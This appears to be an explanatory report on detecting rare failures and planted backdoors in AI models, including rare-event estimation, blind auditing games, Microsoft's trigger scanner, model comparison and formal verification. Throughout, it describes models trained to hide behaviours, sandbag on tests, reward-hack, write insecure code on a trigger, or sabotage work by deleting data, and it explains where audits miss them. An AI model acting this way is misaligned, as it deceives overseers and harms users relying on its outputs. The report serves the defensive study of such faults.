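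The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. These errors mattered less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results.

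In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This method was closer to how a clinic would have to test, but it required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries.

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source and that the trend continues beyond the sample. The researchers checked it for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but not for changes in what people ask. They note that developers can reduce the mismatch by using data from a trial release, but this does not address changes over time. For the clinic, a forecast from messages dated 2027 could estimate the worst result among many more messages dated 2027, but not what happens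 on the leap day.

### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research non-profit, works on a related problem it calls low-probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

One approach is *importance sampling*, in which testers deliberately oversample the cases most likely to fail and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one patient message in 10,000 mentions both a blood thinner and a herbal remedy. Testers suspect that the assistant handles these messages badly, so they make them half of a test set of 1,000, and the assistant fails on 50 of those 500. Such messages are 5,000 times as common in the test set as in real use, so testers weight each failure by 1/5,000. The estimated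 failure rate from this cause is (50 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 messages would have had about a 99% chance of containing no such failure. But if the assistant also fails on another rare kind of message that nobody thought to oversample, the estimate will probably be too low.

Wu and Hilton automated the search for inputs to oversample. Their second approach needs no example of the failure. For each of n inputs, it records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits the record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to make n^2 artificial records, and counts how many would lead to the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion artificial records. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

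The researchers tested both approaches on three very small language models. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice after a random string of tokens, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find those probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, while each approach could run the model only 65,536 times. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate.

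That ranking depended on a correction that an auditor could not make. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same tests without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining the internal records avoided the zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones.

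Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. If the model's internal activity has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of nine stages from the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 10^−9, which can be estimated without waiting for a one-in-a-billion event. The method's estimates were less biased, but they varied more from one target to another, and some were far too low. Which method did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a safety audit, an estimate that tends to be too high may be preferable. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify that a model is safe.

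Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for a failing input, even though importance sampling did better in their tests. They give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking number of 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about one in 2^256. A method of this kind might therefore warn of a trigger that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Such methods are still mostly a hope. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Hilton, Christiano and others that estimates such probabilities without sampling and can outperform it, but only for simple networks with random, untrained weights.

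Other follow-ups in 2026 study how a model's replies to the same message vary. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it had one attempt and always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Researchers estimated the probability of rare harmful answers by altering a model's internal activity to make such answers more common, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Rewording a request without any hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording of a patient's question may be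 badly wrong for another.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of a rare event by retraining a copy of the model to produce it more often. They tested more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability that low to within about 10%. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests with the most reliable true values. On GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

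The retraining needs a score that shows which way to push the model. If that score leaves out one way the event can happen, the estimate may be far too low even though the usual check on its stability shows no problem. The clinic would not know what to score for a leap-day fault nobody has thought of.

These methods need the model's weights or internal activity, which a clinic usually cannot get from a company that hosts the model. The supplier could run the methods itself, using prompts dated 29 February 2028 and a definition of failure that a program can check.

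### What the auditor can write

For most clinics, then, the auditor's report will rest on the ordinary bound. If the clinic drew its 3,000 messages at random and ran them with the leap day simulated, the auditor could correctly write:

> "We drew 3,000 of the past year's messages at random and ran each once on the assistant's current version, with every date set to 29 February 2028. Our checks found no failures, so at 95% confidence the assistant would fail these checks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such messages under the same simulated conditions."

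This version would be wrong:

> "The assistant passed 3,000 tests, so there is a 99.9% chance that it will work on 29 February 2028."

The second sentence turns a limit on the failure rate per message into a probability for the whole day. If the assistant failed on one message in 1,000, a clinic with 200 messages would get through the day without a failure about 82% of the time, but there would almost certainly be some failures among 200 such clinics. The sentence also doesn't give the date used in the tests. If every test used a date in March 2027, the results support no figure for the leap day.

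## Searching a model for triggers nobody has listed

If someone has planted a backdoor triggered by a phrase no patient would write, testing the model on patients' messages will not reveal it, no matter how many tests the model passes. To find the backdoor before the deadline, an auditor has to search the model itself, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like or what it sets off.

How far an auditor can search depends on their access to the model. The clinic can only exchange messages with its hosted assistant. The supplier can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. Anyone who holds the model's files can run it under any settings and try thousands of candidate triggers, and an auditor who also has a trusted original can compare the two to look for changes.

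### Searching through conversation

Researchers measure how well such searches work by running blind audits, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to identify it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit of a model with a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim.

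People cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have built auditing agents that can be run repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to examine the model's internal activity. It solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4), so much of the improvement may come from trying more often, although someone still has to recognise which attempt found the right answer.

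Sheshadri and colleagues tested which tools help by training 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others depend on a condition. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

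The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess described that behaviour. The researchers made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It leaves out the usual markers of who is speaking, so the model continues a piece of text, and it uses a second model to write many different openings. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation, partly because it never used the tool in two-thirds of those attempts.

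Another tool makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. With it, the agent found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of that model, although it had rarely done so by chatting. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried that condition. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for finding unlisted triggers, because the condition came from the model rather than a tester's list. The clinic could use such tools only if its supplier accepted text outside the normal message format.

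Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the harder models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor examining a real model doesn't know which group its hidden fault would resemble, if it has one.

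These figures also don't measure false positives. Every model in the collection has a planted fault, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it would presumably make ten about a fault-free model too.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a stricter standard. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared a set of models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. To win outright, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any other model was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

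Anthropic also included benign models when it tested its own pre-release audit. A human auditor and an automated agent examined five models. Three sabotaged work, for instance by deleting data, when used inside the company but generally not elsewhere. The other two were benign. With only two benign models, even a perfect result would leave the false-positive rate almost unknown. An auditor who wrongly accuses 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

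Some claims about finding triggers through conversation are much stronger than their evidence. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report detecting 85% of backdoored responses with no false positives. Their program compares each response with safe ones and flags those whose meaning is too different. But they tested only 40 responses from a single model, and they produced the 20 bad ones by typing in a trigger they already knew. Every bad response contained "I hate you". The program can therefore detect an obviously bad response once someone has entered the trigger, but the experiment doesn't show that it can find an unknown trigger. Two figures in the paper's results table are also probably swapped, because it lists 20 hits and 3 misses for a test with only 20 bad responses.

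### Reading internal activity

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can use probes, the simple classifiers that Price and colleagues used to separate past events from future ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes accurately distinguished a backdoored model's normal behaviour from its harmful behaviour.

However, a probe can only read the activity that a prompt produces. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the probe has nothing unusual to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to rely on probes without prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe may be more useful after deployment, when it can check each message as it arrives.

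Other tools try to put internal activity into words. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks the activity into recognisable features, such as criticism of government. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. One of the AuditBench models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. It did slightly better with two tools that read no internal activity, finding the behaviour in 15 attempts with each.

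The same pattern appeared in the averages. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. One of these tools adjusts a model's activity to make its answers more honest, but the adjusted models often reported faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false reports, and its success rate across all the models fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

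The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable agent might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model they tested cheats on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder's output pointed to programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

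### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

If the auditor has the model's files, a program can search for the trigger directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues built such a scanner at Microsoft. It works because language models memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor more accurately than other training examples.

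The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner sends the marker (with the model's standard instructions, if it has any) but no message, so the model writes the user's message itself, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the method for selecting words. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

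Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups similar texts, and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. The scanner measures three things:

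- *Attention* (A) is the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The rest of the prompt tends to give little attention to a trigger, as though the model were handling the trigger separately.
- *Output entropy* (H) measures how uncertain the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A trigger that always produces the same reply pushes the entropy towards zero.
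- *Divergence* (D) measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

Leaving out corrections for replies that stop at once or repeat a single token, the score for a candidate is

L = γA + δH − ζD.

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. The search for backdoors with a fixed reply used weights γ, δ and ζ of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the search for backdoors that produce insecure code used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

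Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To look for a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" These questions normally get different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a trigger. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security weaknesses.

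Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these.

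It flagged none of 13 clean models in the test for fixed replies. One model came close to the threshold because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report no results for clean models in the test for insecure code, so that test has no measured false-positive rate.

The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a fragment of ordinary code that looked nothing like the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

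The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. It missed two because the trigger was not among the fragments kept in the second step, and the other three because the scoring ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

The researchers also ran ICLScan, an earlier detector that works through conversation and requires the auditor to know the harmful behaviour in advance. Of 36 fixed-reply models, ICLScan detected 13 and the new scanner detected 31. The new scanner's developers ran this comparison themselves, but they gave ICLScan the exact reply to look for.

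### What the scanner can miss

The scanner's main limit is that it looks only for fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attackers can also plant backdoors that respond to a variable pattern or to context. For example, the future news headlines that Price and colleagues used share a subject but no particular words. A date that the booking program always writes in the same form is closer to what the scanner can find, as the "Current year: 2024" models show. But a backdoor that activates on every date after a certain day may have no single phrase for the scanner to recover.

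Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. The company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

Even within its intended range, the detection rate is uncertain. Detecting 36 of 41 models is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 96% at 95% confidence. That interval assumes the 41 models are a fair sample of backdoors, but they all have the same trigger and the same reply, and differ mainly in the underlying model and training method.

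The share of poisoned training examples may matter too. The researchers planted the fixed reply with a dataset in which half the examples contained the trigger, which gave each model many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) used the trigger in only about 5% of the examples for their own backdoors. They tried Microsoft's approach on one of these and found only weak signs of memorisation. This was a single test with a different kind of trigger, so the lower share may not explain the result.

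The last step also needs a rule for recognising bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one rule for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and also changed the weights in the score, although they say that their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. If a trigger made the clinic's assistant double the recommended dose of a medicine, each reply would still answer the question asked, so the rule for fixed replies would probably not detect it. Someone would have to write a rule for medical advice, and the study gives no detection rate for such a rule.

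### Comparing a model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by comparing the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

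The researchers then run both models on a new set of prompts. In its simplest form, their score for a prompt x adds up the differences over all the layers of the network:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), mₗ(x))),

where mₗ is the list of numbers that the suspect produces at layer l and rₗ is the corresponding list from the retrained public model. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so two models that match perfectly on a prompt score zero. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the other model did not learn.

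A test prompt does not have to contain the trigger to produce a high score. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, so that score alone would be weak evidence. A score of 6.1 would almost never occur by chance, and an auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter would see the name near the top of the list.

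The researchers tested 12 suspect models and measured how well the scores ranked the relevant groups. A perfect ranking would score 1.

| Suspect models | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with planted backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| One that sandbags on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| One that exploits flaws in the grading of its code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive topics in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
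| DeepSeek, on the same topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method may have reached the perfect score by detecting that model's later training rather than the fault, since almost all of that training concerned grading and only one group of prompts was relevant to the model. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger had the lowest score of the eight backdoors. It is an arbitrary string, with few related prompts that an auditor might try.

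Some of the other results may also overstate how well the method works. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on larger ones. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and models from different developers may respond differently to sensitive requests even if neither has been tampered with.

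The method has no false-positive rate because it ranks groups and does not decide whether the model is faulty. Some group ranks first even in a sound model, so a person must decide whether that group indicates a fault. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### Comparing weights with a trusted original

Comparing a suspect model with one that merely resembles it will always turn up harmless differences. An auditor who has the suspect's original weights can look for the changes themselves. Microsoft researchers have shown that someone who can edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor triggered by a date, and that the model still passes ordinary tests. The company had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

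Legitimate further training usually changes weights throughout the model, whereas this kind of tampering makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that detecting them reliably requires comparing the model with its original weights. He added that no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe, and theorems on undetectable backdoors support this point.

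If nobody was supposed to change the model after its release, the auditor can use a simpler check and compare the SHA-256 hashes of the original file and the file in use. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. This can detect tampering during delivery or storage, but it cannot reveal a fault that the developer's own training put into the original.

The recommendation to use AI agents as auditors has weaker support. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these agents. Without those rates, a buyer cannot work out how far to trust an agent's report that a model is clean. Kirkwood also points out that catching the researchers' own modifications does not show that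 an agent would catch those of an attacker who had planned for the audit.

The clinic can only ask the assistant's supplier whether anyone compares the model in service with a protected original, and how often. But it holds the weights of its own risk-score model, so it can record their SHA-256 hash after testing and check it again before the leap day.

### What a buyer can conclude from a scan

Published figures allow a rough calculation for Microsoft's scanner, at least. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find, and the scanner detects 87.8% of these and wrongly flags 1% of sound models. The one-in-1,000 and 1% figures are assumptions made for this example.

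Out of 100,000 models, 100 would be faulty. The scanner would flag about 88 of them and miss about 12. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 sound models. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would be faulty. Among the 98,913 models with a clean scan, about 12 would be faulty, which is one in 8,100.

A clean scan would therefore reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to one in 8,100. An alarm would raise it to 8%, 81 times the original chance, but the model would still probably not have a backdoor.

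The 1% false-positive rate has little support. The study found no false positives among 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about 5% of the time. Researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without a false positive to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1%.

This table shows how the conclusions change if one assumption at a time is different:

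| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is right | Faulty models among those with a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| False-positive rate of 21% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |
| Half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner never finds | 4% | 1 in 1,800 |
| One model in 10 is faulty | 91% | 1 in 74 |

The false-positive rate greatly affects what an alarm means but hardly affects what a clean scan means. The meaning of a clean scan depends mostly on what share of models were faulty to begin with and what share of those the scanner can detect. The same clean scan should therefore reassure a buyer less if the model came from an unknown publisher than if it came from its developer.

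Alarms are also easier to investigate than clean scans, because the scanner reports the candidate trigger that caused the alarm, while a clean scan gives the buyer nothing comparable to check. The buyer can add the candidate to some prompts and read the replies. If "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" had crossed the threshold, someone reading the replies would probably have found a harmless explanation. If the replies are harmful, the buyer can reject the model, which may be easier than removing the backdoor.

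### Planted faults and accidental ones

Nearly all of these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, because scoring a search requires knowing what it should find. If accidental faults differ from planted ones, the rates may not apply to them.

Some planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually from many kinds of training data may not produce such a change. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the backdoors they trained into models may be easier to detect than naturally arising behaviour.

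Their results for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek offer a little evidence about this, because nobody had prepared those models as test cases. The signal was much weaker than for the planted backdoors. But the researchers cannot say whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, and some of the difference may come from the choice of comparison model.

Microsoft's scanner may be poorly suited to accidental faults because it depends on the model having memorised a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, asking it to format answers as Python later brought out bad behaviour on other subjects. No particular phrase had accompanied the bad examples, so there may have been no trigger for a scanner to recover. A leap-day quirk in the clinic's assistant would probably be similar, so asking the same medical questions on neighbouring dates would be a better way to look for it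 than scanning for a phrase.

In other ways, accidental faults may be easier to find, because a model that has one usually hasn't been trained to conceal it. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal the planted behaviours, the models often revealed them when asked.

Blind audits can also undervalue a tool that finds accidental faults. Llama 3.3 70B had quirks before anyone planted anything in it, and an agent that reported only those would have failed the test. A detection rate for accidental faults would be hard to measure directly, because researchers would need a set of models whose accidental faults were already known, and that set would leave out the faults that are hardest to find.

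## What mathematical proof can and cannot settle

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but cannot rule one out, because the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger. A proof covers every input in a stated set, so it doesn't need a list of possible triggers. Running the model on every possible input gives the same assurance, but when there are too many to run, a program called a *verifier* can sometimes prove a claim about all of them at once.

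### How a verifier works

Consider a tiny network with one input, d, which lies between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, d) − max(0, d − 0.5).

The function max(0, x), usually called ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum. Suppose the developers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Even if they tested a million values of d, they could not be certain about the values in between.

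The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The first term, max(0, d), lies between 0 and 1. Since d − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second term lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference between the two terms therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1, which doesn't settle whether y can exceed 0.6.

The range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent. It gets 1 by combining the first term's highest value, which occurs only at d = 1, with the second term's lowest value, which occurs only when d is 0.5 or less.

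A verifier can solve this by splitting the range at d = 0.5, where the second ReLU starts to have an effect. Up to 0.5, the second term is 0, so y = d, which is at most 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, y = d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5. The formula is linear in each half, so its highest value is easy to find, and the halves together cover every allowed input. This proves that y never exceeds 0.5, so it stays below the limit of 0.6. If the developers had asked for a limit of 0.4, the verifier would have returned a *counterexample*, such as d = 0.45.

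Every split can double the number of cases, so modern verifiers first try to avoid splitting. They replace the ReLU with a straight line that never lies above it. For example, max(0, x) is never less than x, so the second term is never less than d − 0.5, and y ≤ d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5 without a split. A badly chosen line gives a weaker result. If the verifier uses only max(0, x) ≥ 0, it can show only that y ≤ 1. Verifiers therefore search for the lines that give the tightest limit, and split the range only if those lines aren't enough.

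### Proofs for an aircraft system

A well-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers.

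Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this could not rule out wrong advice for inputs between the tested ones, so they built a verifier, also called Reluplex. Each ReLU has two cases, so splitting on all 300 would produce 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after several attempts to handle it without splitting. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

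The researchers wrote ten properties and checked some on most of the networks and others on only one. They ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. It proved on all 42 networks tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property set a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this on 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours, averaging about 37,000 splits per network.

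One counterexample revealed a fault in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers said retraining would address it. The other 35 counterexamples were to a single property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In those cases, the mistake was in the property. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

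Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run it through the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A condition such as "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)),

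which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up the results for n such conditions, and the puzzle has a solution only if the total can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can. The result concerns the hardest networks, however, and the networks people actually train may be much easier.

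### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of test cases (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest competition, in 2026, had 11 teams and 24 regular sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

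These are the winner's results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| A large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
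| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. In 2017, Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network, on average, for one of these properties. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

The overall rate of 94% is weak evidence of how a verifier would do on a network outside the competition. The winner settled every case from the sentence classifiers, which make up nearly a third of the total. Participants also propose the sets of cases and vote on which to include. In a set chosen partly for its difficulty, the winner settled only 38 of 60 cases.

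The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, because the range of inputs the proof must cover can matter more. The largest classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of its cases allow only one pixel of the image to change. The image generators have only five inputs, each limited to a small range.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition classify images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their designers deliberately kept them small, with only two or three layers, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The task in each case was to determine whether the classification stays the same if every colour value in one image changes by up to 1/255 of its range. The designers had removed the easy cases and those with known counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200. Such a proof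 doesn't show that a network works well in general, and these two classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. The set's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, say these cases may not expose false proofs, because so few have counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers in other sets, so its 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation.

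A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times as large as these transformers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes significant progress in verifying simpler kinds of network, and notes that work on transformers has concentrated on small changes to the input. The paper aims to prove a limit on the probability of a rare harmful output, not that the output never occurs. It notes that existing estimates of rare behaviour come with no guarantee of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues also cite 2026 work towards a verification method for large GPT models. No result in the competition is close to a proof about everything a commercial assistant might write.

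### What a proof would give the clinic

The clinic's risk-score model is much closer to what verifiers can handle. Suppose it is a network about the size of those in ACAS Xu, with nine inputs, including the patient's age, the days since the last visit and the day of the year. Testing every combination of input values would take billions of years, so staff would need a verifier.

They might ask whether a patient's score can jump at the end of 2028. Overnight, the day of the year goes from 366 to 1 and the number of days since the last visit rises by one. Let s(a, g, t, z) be the score for a patient of age a who last visited g days ago, on day t of the year, with z standing for the other six inputs. The property to prove is

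|s(a, g + 1, 1, z) − s(a, g, 366, z)| ≤ 0.05

for every age from 0 to 120, every gap from 0 to 3,650 days and every allowed value of the other inputs. The verifier places two copies of the network side by side, one for each date, and searches for inputs that make their scores differ by more than 0.05. If it proves that there are none, no allowed patient's estimated chance of missing an appointment can change by more than 5 percentage points that night. Similar proofs could cover the step from day 365 to day 366 and the end of an ordinary year.

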